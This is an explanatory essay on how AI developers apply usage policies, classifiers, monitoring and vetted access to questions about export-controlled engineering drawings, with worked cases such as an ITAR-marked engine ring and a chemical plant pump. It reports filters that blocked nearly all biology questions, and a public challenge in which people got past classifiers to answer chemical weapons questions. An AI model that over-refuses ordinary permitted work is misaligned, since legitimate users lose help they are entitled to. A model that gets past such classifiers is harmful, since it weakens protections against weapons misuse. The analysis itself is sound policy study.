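By default, the Model Spec also treats text inside an uploaded file or image as information with no authority over the model. The model should therefore weigh a title block note that reads "cleared for public release" as evidence rather than treat it as permission. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning any change to these rules.

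Anthropic's weapons clause makes no exception for uploaded material. Its ban on modifying and testing weapons would cover correcting a drawing or troubleshooting a prototype. The clause does not clearly forbid translating the labels, so the two companies may reach similar answers for different reasons.

### What the safety frameworks leave out

The safety frameworks cover far fewer subjects than the usage policies. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI development. A model could become excellent at explaining jet engine castings or rocket pumps without crossing any of these thresholds.

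An earlier threshold, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), covered models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models for which the company could not rule this out. The report measured added harm against a fixed baseline of the tools attackers had in 2023.

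Export lists have thousands of entries for items that could never meet such a threshold, including gravity meters, lasers, ceramic composites, machine tools, and brackets that are controlled only because they belong to a military aircraft. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice also give special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so complying with them gives a developer little reason to look at the rest of the control lists.

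There is a good argument for concentrating on the worst weapons, since safety frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes and explaining one controlled bracket will not cause one. Specialists who can write reliable rules are also scarce, and a company that spread them across every controlled item would protect none of those items well. But the companies' lawyers cannot treat the frameworks as export compliance. Anthropic has published detailed rules for its cybersecurity filters and described its biology filters, and it does not appear to have done the same for conventional military engineering. The response to a question about an unpublished drawing of a military pump therefore depends mostly on the model's training and judgment.

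### Training, filters, monitoring and vetting

Written rules work only if the company can make the model and its users follow them. Developers first train models to decline dangerous requests, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. The company usually writes the document to describe the behavior it expects up to three months ahead, and no training process can cover every situation users create.

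Classifiers separate from the model check its work. Anthropic describes classifiers that read the user's request and the model's answer during the conversation and block answers that would help with a weapon. These have to be fast because the user is waiting. The company also runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterward. These can run more slowly, so they can catch things the first check missed, though by then the user may have read the answer.

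When monitoring suggests a violation, Anthropic may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. It also says that being blocked does not by itself mean someone broke the policy, which matters to anyone whose honest work resembles a dangerous project.

Vetted access relaxes the filters for people the company has checked. When deciding whether to exempt an organization from its weapons classifiers, Anthropic examined whether the organization was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Anthropic now has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved cybersecurity defenders. None of these programs covers an engineer at a pump manufacturer whose requests keep getting blocked.

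Anthropic's best published evidence on classifiers comes from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by an early version of them to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. It cautions that the classifiers it later deployed may be easier to defeat because they are smaller and aim to block fewer harmless requests.

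Anthropic treats this as encouraging because it expects a beginner to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a filter catches only one harmful request in five, a single request has an 80% chance of getting through, but the chance that thirty in a row all get through is about 0.1% (0.8³⁰) if each outcome is independent. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because someone who finds a trick that works once will use it again. This is why Anthropic worries most about techniques that work on nearly every question in a subject.

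The same results are less encouraging about short requests, since 339 people did get one answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, but it thought these were less likely for the weapons it was considering. They may be common in engineering. A workshop stuck only on finishing the seal rings may need just one good explanation, and a filter designed around long projects might never flag that request.

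Some filters also depend on outside knowledge. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. A company would struggle to build such a filter alone, because much of the information it has to recognize is classified and most of the company's staff aren't allowed to see it. Conventional military engineering presents a similar problem, because contractors and governments own the unpublished drawings that a filter should recognize.

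### Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories

The most detailed public account of where a developer draws the line is Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, published after the June 2026 dispute over the model's safeguards. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, smuggling out stolen data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
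| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing code that exploits a flaw, testing the security of industrial control systems | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws, discussing textbook security practices | Allow, apart from mistakes |

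Anthropic prohibits an activity when it offers attackers far more than defenders, is plainly criminal or could contribute to very great harm. The company admits that defenders regularly use some of these techniques too. High-risk activities are part of many security specialists' daily work, and their legitimacy depends on who does them and with whose permission. Anthropic blocks them for now because a classifier can seldom identify either from a stranger's request.

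The benign category resembles the ITAR's exemption for general engineering principles, since both cover what schools commonly teach. The high-risk category has no close counterpart in export law. It includes finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, so a request can become less restricted when a competitor improves its model.

The table's categories mostly sort requests by activity. That works for ransomware, because writing it is suspicious whatever computer it is for. But diagnosing a leak is the same activity for a farm pump and a rocket pump, so a developer adapting the table for engineering drawings would also need to consider the machine.

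Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. If a user finds a small gap in the filters, the answer they get will probably come from the harmless band rather than the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the blocks to frustrate users.

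### Counting the harmless requests

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people when malicious requests are rare. If a model receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones.

- Malicious requests blocked: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless requests blocked: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

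The filter classifies about 99% of requests correctly, but only about one in 1,050 of the requests it blocks is malicious.

Lowering the rate of false alarms helps a great deal, but the rate has to become very small before most blocks are justified.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests among those blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
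| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

A wider safety margin catches more malicious requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If the developer in this example widened the margin so that the filter caught 99 malicious requests instead of 95, and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, the filter would block another 400,000 harmless requests to stop those four.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier, with the same error rates, reviewed everything the first one flagged. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 malicious requests and only about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless ones. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both flag requests for containing the word "centrifuge", the second will repeat the first one's errors.

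### Who gets blocked

False alarms fall unevenly on a model's users. Someone planning a wedding will probably never trigger one, but a student writing about how enrichment works, a technician repairing a pump at a chemical plant and a safety engineer asking which valve failure would do the most damage all use words that filters screen for. At the average false-alarm rate of 1%, a person who asks 30 questions has about a 26% chance of being blocked at least once. Students and workers like these would face a much higher rate because nearly all of their questions fall close to the boundary.

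Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as the company acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the model's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and illustrates this with the question "What is protein?"

When the system blocked these users' questions, it passed them to a less capable model instead. The difference may hardly matter for a biology student, but it could matter more for someone with a crowded piping diagram, because a weaker model might trace the wrong pipe.

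The company accepted the drawback in biology because a mistake could do serious harm. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and dangerous work in this field can closely resemble medicine. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filters.

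In the example with 10 million requests, if each of the 100,000 wrongful blocks wastes ten minutes, together they waste about 16,700 hours, or roughly 175 hours for each malicious request stopped. Suppose that stopping one malicious request lowers the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people by only one in 10,000. That saves a tenth of a life on average, and most people would accept 175 hours of inconvenience for that. The estimate is crude, and a block may delay a safety engineer by far more than ten minutes, but the harm from an attack is so large that fairly big errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

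The same calculation gives a different result for most controlled machinery. If a malicious user could get the advice from a maintenance manual or another company's model, the block prevents almost nothing and the 175 hours achieve very little. However, the calculation does not affect whether an answer needs an export license.

Better rules can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked without giving up much protection. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. In the company's tests, the change cut biology blocks by about 85%. People asking about a lab result or a school assignment benefited most. The filters still covered virology, toxicology and molecular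 design, so professional researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

Anthropic intends to rely on vetted access for these users. A drug company can assign someone to fill in the application and answer questions about its security. A repair technician with one leaking pump is much less likely to apply and will probably take the question to another model.

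## Four diagrams put through the tests

A model has seconds to decide how to respond to a stranger's drawing, so its developer needs a fixed order for asking about the item, the help and the user. Export compliance offices already use charts that set out such an order, but officials and universities designed them for shipments and research projects, and they omit some factors that matter when explaining a diagram.

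### Official decision trees

The EAR include an official decision tree, which Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces. It starts with whether the EAR cover the item, followed by the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, the country chart and any license exception. Before going ahead without a license, the exporter also checks seven general prohibitions on matters such as barred recipients, forbidden uses, embargoes and Americans' support for weapons programs.

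The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* sets out the steps for classifying an item. Exporters start with the Munitions List and stop there if it describes the item. Otherwise, they check the entries for military and space items that used to be under the ITAR, then the remaining entries, and settle on EAR99 only if nothing fits. The flow chart version, *CCL Order of Review*, includes a warning that the EAR also extend to certain activities, but it has no questions about them. The agency's other charts, listed on its *Decision tools* page, cover a cybersecurity exception and foreign-made products.

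Some universities ask researchers directly about technical help. The fifth of nine questions in the University of Maine's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2021) is whether a project involves giving technical information or instructions about listed items. A researcher who answers yes must contact the compliance office, whether the instructions explain a symbol or a production method. Maine's tree also covers listed items before publication, so a researcher who wants to discuss a published paper on a listed sensor with a foreign colleague must contact the office too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) starts with publication instead and includes a question about restrictions such as "Official Use Only".

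When a case is unclear, these trees mostly refer people to a specialist. Florida International University's *Decision Tree Tools for Self-Classification* explains why, calling the regulations "ambiguous, internally inconsistent". It says researchers may need to contribute their technical knowledge but should not classify anything without the export control office. UMass Dartmouth's *Decision Tool* has a "Gray Area" column for projects moving from open research toward controlled technology.

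If the specialist is also unsure, the government can decide. The State Department's commodity jurisdiction procedure covers doubts about services as well as articles, according to eCFR's *§ 120.4 Commodity jurisdiction*. AUECO, an association of university export control officers, says a ruling takes about 60 days. Australia's process is closer to what an AI developer needs, because the export regulator will assess whether "a particular activity" is controlled, not only whether an item is, according to the Department of Defence's *DEC Compliance Session Response to Questions* (2025). A developer could use either process to settle a general rule in advance, but a model can't use them during a conversation.

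### A procedure for explanations

The procedure below is an illustration, not law or any company's policy. The British government's *Export controls on academic research* also uses invented cases as illustrations and warns that they are not an authoritative interpretation of the legislation. The procedure assumes that an AI company needs permission wherever an American engineer would. That assumption is cautious, since no agency has confirmed it.

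1. **Identify the item.** Work out what the drawing shows, what larger machine the part belongs to, and what the item would become if the user followed the advice.
2. **Find the rung.** Decide how far up the ladder the request goes, from naming a part to diagnosing a failed one.
3. **Ask whether the content is controlled.** Check whether the answer would contain information "required" for a listed item.
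4. **Ask whether the help is a service.** Check whether the answer would help a foreign person make, repair or use a military item.
5. **Check the exemptions.** Look for a published source for each specific claim. Public facts are not controlled content, but using them to help with a military item can still need approval.
6. **Weigh the recipient and purpose.** Consider what the user has said, what the drawing shows and what the account's history suggests.
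7. **Estimate the uplift.** Ask how much the answer would add to the ability of someone who meant to misuse it.
8. **Choose a response.** Answer, answer in part, ask for context, or decline.

An answer has to be acceptable under both the legal questions and the uplift estimate. A partial answer usually means explaining the diagram at a lower level that raises no problem under either. Asking for context is worthwhile only if the reply could change the result, and an unverified claim of American citizenship often should not change it.

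The University of Leeds' *Export controls flowchart* (2022) tells researchers to repeat its steps if the project or the participants change. In a conversation with a model, the rung can change with every message, so the model has to repeat the steps each time.

### Weighing misuse against lost benefit

When the law allows an answer, the developer still has to decide whether to give it. The underlying trade-off is to decline when

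*p* × *u* × *h* > *b*

- *p* is the chance that the person asking would use the answer to cause a particular harm.
- *u* is the uplift, or how much the answer raises that person's chance of succeeding, compared with the best help available elsewhere.
- *h* is the size of the harm if they succeed.
- *b* is the benefit that honest users lose if the model declines, in the same unit as *h*. It also depends on what they could get elsewhere.

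The chance of misuse, *p*, is a guess. Developers can count the requests their filters block, but they rarely learn what a user went on to do. A trial could measure *u*, but the large trials so far have tested biology and hacking, so *u* is also a guess for engineering drawings. The harm, *h*, is a rough estimate for an industrial accident and little better than a guess for a weapon. The benefit, *b*, is the easiest to estimate, because engineers charge for this kind of advice and factory managers know what a day's lost production costs.

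If each of the three terms on the left could be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The inequality therefore can't settle close cases, but many drawings are not close cases. The product for a farm pump could be wrong by that much, and explaining the pump would still be worthwhile.

A license requirement does not belong in the inequality, because a company can't make up for a missing license by showing that its answer did a lot of good.

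### A textbook jet engine cycle

Suppose a user uploads a textbook diagram of a jet engine's thermodynamic cycle and asks what its four lines mean. The model explains that the engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel at roughly constant pressure, lets the hot gas expand, and loses the remaining heat to the atmosphere. If the user asks why designers want high compression, the model can give the textbook formula for ideal efficiency, 1 − *r*^(−0.286), where *r* is the pressure after compression divided by the pressure before it. A ratio of 10 gives about 48%, and a ratio of 20 gives about 58%.

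The diagram doesn't show any particular engine, and the answer contains only general principles that engineering students learn. The uplift is close to zero because the user evidently has the textbook. The model should answer in full.

Changing the user makes no difference, even if the new user is in an embargoed country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* exempts published information from the EAR's embargo rules. The British guidance *Export controls applying to academic research* says export controls are unlikely to be a concern for undergraduate courses, since most of what they teach is public.

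The answer changes if a mechanic in a foreign air force uploads the same diagram with test readings from a fighter's engine and asks why the engine produces less thrust than the cycle predicts. The thermodynamics is the same, but the model would now be helping a foreign person maintain a military item, which requires the State Department's approval even if every fact is public.

The answer might not consist only of public facts, either. Florida State University quotes the State Department as saying that a party can seldom "aggregate public domain data" to apply it to a defense article without using proprietary information or creating a data set that is not itself public. This suggests that a new combination of public facts can be controlled, although "seldom" allows for exceptions. Giving the explanation in a classroom would not solve the problem. The New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control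 Definitions* says that the EAR's exemption for catalog courses does not extend to items on the Munitions List, because teaching people about them qualifies as a defense service.

The model can still explain why real engines in general fall short of the ideal cycle, for example because of friction and gas leaking past the blades, without working through the mechanic's readings.

### A marked drawing of a military engine part

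The second user uploads a production drawing of a metal ring. The title block names a fighter jet's engine, and the drawing carries an ITAR export warning. The user asks for a manufacturing plan and a table of every dimension. The model has no reliable information about who the user is.

The official order of review stops at the first question because the part appears to be on the Munitions List. The table would repeat technical data, and the plan would add production know-how that isn't in the drawing. No exemption seems to apply. The model should decline both requests and explain why, but a change in one fact can change the result.

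| Changed fact | Does the response change? |
|---|---|
| The user asks only what the surface-finish symbol means | Yes. The model answers, because the symbol means the same on a farm pump |
| The user works for the engine's maker, and the provider has verified that only Americans can use the account or see its data | Yes. The model can answer in full |
| The user says the ring is for a museum display | No. A civilian purpose does not by itself take an item out of the ITAR |
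| The user crops out the warning but leaves the title block | No. The engine's name is enough |
| The user crops out both | Probably, but it should not. The part is still controlled, and the model sees only a metal ring |
| The maker's template printed the warning on a drawing of a farm pump | Yes. The model asks about the warning and can probably answer |

The rule behind the museum example comes from a note to section 120.3 of the ITAR, reproduced on CustomsMobile. The procedure fails on the fully cropped drawing because every later step depends on identifying the item, and the user has removed the evidence needed to identify it. Refusing to discuss any unidentified metal ring would not solve this, since most of them come from ordinary machines.

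A user could also redraw the part, and the clean copy would look like their own work. But for some engine technology under the EAR, redrawing it abroad does not remove American control. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the technology keeps its American origin when "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled abroad" with other technology.

The verified account matters because American law treats some conversations inside the country as "deemed exports". The UK has no deemed exports, and the recipient's nationality is not a factor, according to *Export controls applying to academic research*. If a British company's model ran on a server in Britain and explained a British drawing to a Chinese engineer in Bristol, the explanation would not normally be an export. The exception, according to Lancaster University's *Export Controls*, is a transfer within the UK when someone knows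 that the final use is in a weapon of mass destruction abroad.

Some harmless answers about military parts would still need a license. The aircraft in the Honeywell case included the A-7H, a Greek version of an attack jet that American forces stopped flying decades ago, as TWZ points out. The government did not find that the drawings sent to Canada, Ireland, Mexico and Taiwan had harmed national security, but it still counted those exports as violations.

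Suppose a foreign user uploads a marked drawing of an A-7H bracket and asks how a workshop would machine it. The answer might help someone restore an old aircraft and would add almost nothing to any country's military strength, so *p* × *u* × *h* is tiny. The model should still decline because the answer would probably need approval, even though uplift alone would justify answering.

### A product just below a threshold

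The third user runs a small workshop and owns a commercial signal generator that reaches 399 MHz. Suppose an entry on the Commerce Control List covers generators that reach 400 MHz, as in BIS's imaginary example of product X. The user uploads the schematic and asks how to make the generator reach 401 MHz.

The model has to identify two items, the current generator and the version the owner wants. The current generator is EAR99, but the version the owner wants is on the Commerce Control List. An unpublished explanation of D or E, the techniques that take the product past the threshold, is therefore controlled. Neither version is military, so the help is not a defense service.

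Whether the explanation needs a license depends on its destination, so the model should ask about that, and it can also ask what the extra 2 MHz are for. Asking is more useful here than with the user who has the fighter part, because the Bureau of Industry and Security lets exporters rely on a customer's statements unless something looks wrong. In the meantime, the model can explain the schematic and suggest ordinary improvements, such as a cleaner power supply.

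If the owner is an American in Ohio with no foreign staff or customers, there is no export and the model can explain D. If the owner is in a country that needs a license, the model should leave D out. If the generator's maker has described D on an open website, the technique is published, and the model can explain it in either country unless the owner wants it for a weapon. The rung also matters. Finding out why the generator drifts at 399 MHz involves only common techniques, so the model can help with that almost anywhere.

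An owner who doubts the classification can also ask the manufacturer, as the Bureau of Industry and Security suggests. This is probably the best first step, since the manufacturer knows which techniques keep its product below the threshold.

The legal threshold is a poor measure of uplift in this case. Going from 399 to 401 MHz raises the generator's frequency by half a percent. If the owner had started with a 100 MHz model and asked how to reach 399, the advice would have almost quadrupled the frequency without using a controlled technique. A control list needs a cutoff, and exporters benefit from knowing exactly where it is, but a developer should not assume that answers just above it are much more dangerous than answers just below.

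### A piping diagram and a failing unit

The last user uploads a chemical plant's piping diagram and says the seal on one pump fails every few weeks. Suppose nothing on the diagram is on a control list. The request is on the highest rung because the user wants a diagnosis, but it involves no military item and no listed technology to disclose.

To find the fault, the model has to ask which liquid the pump moves, how hot the liquid is, and what happens before each failure. The replies also indicate what the plant makes, so the model learns about the user's purpose without interrogating them. If the details fit a fertilizer plant, the model should answer, because a leaking seal can injure people working nearby.

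The inequality shows how suspicious the model would have to be before it declined. Suppose the diagnosis would save an honest plant $20,000. Suppose also that it would raise a weapon maker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and that success would do $10 billion of harm. The two sides are equal when

*p* = *b* / (*u* × *h*) = 20,000 / (0.1 × 10,000,000,000) = 0.00002

The model should therefore decline if it thinks that more than one in 50,000 people who send such a detailed request are making a weapon. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows that a small chance of misuse can outweigh an ordinary benefit when the possible harm is very large. Consistent details about fertilizer would put the chance far below that level, while a refusal to name the liquid might put it above.

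If the user mentions that the plant makes a nerve agent, the legal position changes, even though the pump is still unlisted. An American would need a license to provide the help, and the University of Cambridge's *Guidance for technology and software controls* (2025) indicates that a British export would probably be controlled too. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* adds that the British controls on such weapons take priority over the exemptions for public information and basic research. The model should decline to help with the plant at all, even with symbols that it would have explained on the fighter drawing.

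In the hardest version, the plant and its purpose are the same, but the user hides them by calling the liquid a "process fluid" and saying the plant makes dye. No list covers the pump, the seal or the advice, and nothing the user has said triggers the catch-all rules. The diagnosis could still be the most dangerous answer in any of these cases because, like Stemmler's repair of the Iraqi test rig, it could fix the one fault holding up a weapons program.

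Only the uplift estimate could stop the model from giving this answer, and only if something makes the model suspicious. Evasiveness may be enough, since the Bureau of Industry and Security lists a customer's reluctance to discuss the end use as a red flag. If the user still won't identify the liquid, the model should give only general advice about seals. This approach will give a worse answer to some honest engineers whose employers keep the process secret, and it won't prevent a user who tells a consistent lie about dye from getting a full answer.

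Finally, suppose the fertilizer plant's user asks how someone could make the pump fail. Answering would take the same knowledge of seals, and if the user lives in the same town as the plant, there may be no export for the law to control. Engineers ask this question in safety reviews, so the model should not refuse outright. It can explain how to do such a review and which protections a plant of this kind normally has. It should point out the weakest valve on the diagram only if the provider has verified that the account belongs to the plant's operator.
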